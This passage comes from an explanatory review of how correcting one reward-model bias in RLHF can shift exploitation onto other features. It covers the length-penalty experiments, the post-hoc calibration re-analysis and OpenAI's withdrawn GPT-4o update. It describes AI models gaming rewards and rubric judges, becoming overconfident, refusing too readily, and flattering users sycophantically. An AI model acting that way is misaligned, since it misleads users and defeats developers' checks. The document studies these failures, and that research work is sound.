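| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

The best repairs nearly closed the gap between the two tests, while the worst barely helped on the reversed test and worsened results on the ordinary one. Rebalancing alone achieved almost all of the gain in AUC, though it left more information about sex in the disease numbers. All of these repairs need labels for the cue. Müller and Berens warn that controlling one cue does not rule out others, and cite work on Covid-19 detectors that can switch to a different cue once the first is removed.

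Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this switch directly in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They made pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object predicted the type of car. When a method suppressed the one shortcut it had labels for, the classifier relied more on the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that performance still improved on images where neither shortcut was available. A developer who looked only at those images would have concluded that the repair had worked.

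### Subtracting length from a reward

Lamparth and colleagues argue that something similar happens in RLHF, and call it reward bias substitution. A correction stops the policy from exploiting one feature, but training then changes another surface feature, and answer quality stays the same or falls. This can happen even if the reward model's preferences stay the same, because the policy changes.

Developers check a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. A policy trained against that reward model then gives its own set of answers, called the policy-induced distribution. The argument depends on the difference between the two, because developers measure and correct a bias on the audit distribution, but the correction takes effect on the policy-induced distribution.

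In its simplest form, the correction is

$$R' = R - g\,\varphi,$$

where *R* is the original reward, φ is the unwanted feature and *g* is the reward's measured reliance on it. To find *g*, the developer regresses the rewards on all the tracked features at once, using the audit distribution, and takes the coefficient for φ. After the subtraction, the measured reliance on φ is exactly zero on the audit distribution, and the reliance on every other tracked feature is unchanged. An audit of the targeted feature therefore passes by construction.

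Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up its length, stated confidence and correctness, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average answer. Only correctness makes an answer better. The measured reliance on length is 1, so the corrected reward is confidence plus correctness.

RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Under the standard version of this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the features have a joint normal distribution, the average of feature *j* then moves by

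$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k c_k\,\rho_{jk},$$

where $c_k$ is the reward's weight on feature *k* and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two features in the starting policy's answers. Rewarding length therefore also raises anything that tends to accompany length, and lowers anything that tends to be missing from long answers.

Suppose β is 1 and policy A's longer answers are less confident (a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence) and slightly more often right (+0.3 between length and correctness). In policy B, length is unrelated to confidence, and longer answers are slightly more often wrong (−0.3). Confidence and correctness are unrelated in both policies. Training changes the averages as follows.

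| Starting policy and reward | Length | Confidence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original reward | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| A, corrected reward | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| B, original reward | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| B, corrected reward | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

For policy A, the correction makes the answers shorter, but also more confident and less correct. The reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. The length bonus had indirectly limited confidence, because long answers came with hedges, and the correction removed that limit. For policy B, the same correction does exactly what the developer wanted.

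### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these cases apart

The audit distribution contains the same answers in A and B, with the same original rewards, corrected rewards, features and true quality. Any score computed from these is therefore the same in both cases, whether the correction later helps or harms. Adding more features or test answers would not change this, because they would also be identical in both cases.

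Lamparth and colleagues prove this in general form with four starting policies, each leading to a different outcome. They classify the outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the surface features that the correction did not target.

| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Other surface features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
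| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition counts any change in another surface feature, including a decrease. In the case that the published proof labels harmful substitution, the second feature decreases, so the policy exploits it less. Reversing the sign of one correlation makes the feature increase, as in policy A, and the proof still holds. But under this definition, a length correction that also reduced overconfidence would count as contaminated, which seems harsh.

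The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the starting policy's own answers. If they are the same and β is known, a developer can weight each audit answer by $e^{R'/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do, though this works badly when training favours answers that the starting policy hardly ever gives. The proof also assumes single-turn conversations, bounded rewards and training that finds the best policy exactly. No tracked feature may duplicate the others, and each must be able to vary while the rest stay fixed. The last condition is only roughly true of real text, since a five-word answer can't contain 20 bullet points.

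The result shows that an audit can't guarantee against misleading cases, but not that such cases are common, and audit scores can still be useful predictors. The paper cites *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2025), which trained policies against ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

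Another problem is that a score based only on the order of answers doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the drift penalty. A correction usually changes the spread of the rewards too, so a policy trained afterward may behave differently partly because the penalty has become stronger or weaker relative to the rewards.

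A developer can find out which outcome occurred by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing their answers. The outcomes are defined by how true quality and the other features change between the two policies, so measuring those changes identifies the outcome. This is difficult in practice because it requires a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's faults, and a list of surface features to watch. Even then, the developer can rule out substitution only among the listed features.

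### A length penalty during training

To see whether this happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, against the Llama-based Skywork reward model. The algorithm compared the rewards of four answers to the same prompt and reinforced the better ones. The team subtracted λ points from each reward for every 100 tokens in the answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They did four 600-step training runs at each setting, each with a different random seed.

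The researchers then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and rates its confidence in it.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
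| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have been satisfied. But the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong, became more confident, and its confidence became a less reliable indicator of which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so RLHF alone did not cause them. The harm is statistically clear only at the strongest setting, and even there it varied a lot between seeds (the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52).

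The team interprets the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and reward models already give confident answers higher scores. But most of the rise in calibration error comes from the lost accuracy. Average confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by 15, so the model would have become badly overconfident even if its stated confidence had not changed. The team didn't test whether the reward model's bias towards confidence drove the change, but suggests an analysis that could test this.

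The penalty also did more than cancel the reward model's preference for longer answers. That preference was weak, and training without the penalty made answers only 12 tokens longer. At the strongest setting, 100 extra tokens lowered the score by eight points, whereas inventing details about an event that never happened had raised the same reward model's score by about 2.5 points. So the experiment is better evidence about strongly rewarding brevity than about removing a weak length bias. It also used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

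A 2025 paper by Miao and colleagues, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, offers some support from a different setting. As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, policies trained with a fixed length penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too readily. This evidence comes from examples, with no measured comparison to unpenalised policies.

Penalising length might also make a policy more sycophantic. The team analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to forum posts describing a conflict in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. But when the models gave separate one-word verdicts on the same posts, the verdicts had no reliable link with the length of the longer answers.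 In the training experiment, the length penalty did not clearly change how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

### A correction that passed its own check

The paper also re-examines a length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* by Huang and colleagues. This method fits a smooth curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

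However, best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. The table shows the correlation within prompts and how often a length-adjusted LLM judge preferred the answers chosen after the correction to those chosen before it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |
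| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |

After the correction, three of the four recent reward models depended on length more strongly than before, and now favoured short answers. The correction had removed a relation with length that existed mostly across different prompts, and had created one among answers to the same prompt. On school mathematics, all four models came to favour longer solutions, more strongly than they had favoured either long or short ones before. The Allen Institute's model chose a correct solution 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

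The effect on the chosen answers was smaller than the correlations suggest. The win rate fell below 50% for two reward models and rose above it for two others, never by more than two points. The model whose length preference changed most had the highest win rate. Using a linear probe to remove a direction from the activations worked better on the same test. Four of the five models had win rates above 50%, but the Allen Institute's model fell to 46.2%.

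This failure is also easier to catch than the proof might suggest. A developer could have found it before any selection took place by computing the within-prompt correlation on a fixed set of answers. The original check failed because it pooled answers to different prompts, a mistake that has also made pneumonia detectors look good.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing reward-model biases and found none with the evidence needed to certify a successful repair. In five, including the linear-probe method that three of the reviewers had helped develop, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these five, the evidence comes from the team's own tests above. Another twelve reported better results from the trained or selected answers but did not measure enough other surface features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure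 the effect on the final answers. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. Most of these methods may still work well, since a missing measurement doesn't show that a method failed.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

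OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to increase it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

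The mechanism in this case is close to the one in policy A. One part of the reward had been restraining a fault in another part, and a change that seemed harmless made it restrain the fault less. This was not substitution in the strict sense, since nobody had set out to remove a shortcut. OpenAI did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one signal at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each signal contributed.

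Several checks missed the model's sycophancy. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

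The user trial is the most instructive failure because it tested the trained model's own answers on real people and still missed the problem. It measured whether users liked the answers, which is much the same thing that the new reward signal had encouraged. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy separately to catch the problem, and later said it would make such tests part of the release process.

### Do other safeguards limit the damage?

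A developer might reply that RLHF already has protections against a faulty reward. The drift penalty keeps the policy close to a model that behaved acceptably, an ensemble of reward models can limit the effect of one model's quirks, and checkable rewards don't depend on style.

A drift penalty limits the damage, but it also limits the benefit of training. In the example of policy A, doubling β would halve the correctness lost to the correction, from 0.3 to 0.15, and halve what the policy gains from training, from 1.0 to 0.5. The proof already assumes a drift penalty, and the length experiment used one. However, a 2025 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, *Correlated Proxies*, proves that a suitable penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward, provided that the flawed reward correlates with the true one on the starting policy's answers. In the ten-model study by Wen and colleagues, a moderate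 penalty raised the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final result from 0.61 to 0.67, making audits only slightly more trustworthy.

An ensemble of reward models helps when its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that an ensemble chose better answers than a single reward model but kept the faults that all its members shared, such as a preference for longer summaries. Shared faults seem likely among current reward models. All five that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged one, and averaging their scores would keep that preference.

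Checkable rewards are the strongest of the three protections where they apply. If the length experiment had also rewarded correct answers to trivia questions, the policy's 15-point loss of accuracy would have lowered its reward. But checkable rewards protect only what they check. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a reward for correctness alone made a language model more overconfident. *Shorten After You're Right*, a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues, reports that adding a length penalty to a checkable reward throughout training can make a reasoning model's working collapse. It proposes penalising length only once the model is getting answers right.

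For tasks without a single right answer, developers increasingly have an LLM judge grade answers against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), suggests that a policy can exploit this grading in a similar way, even though it looks more like checking facts than judging style. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the results. When a weak judge graded answers during training, stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and longer answers satisfied more of these. In a single training run, judges who did not see the rubric rated the trained model as more complete than the original, but less accurate, less concise and worse overall.
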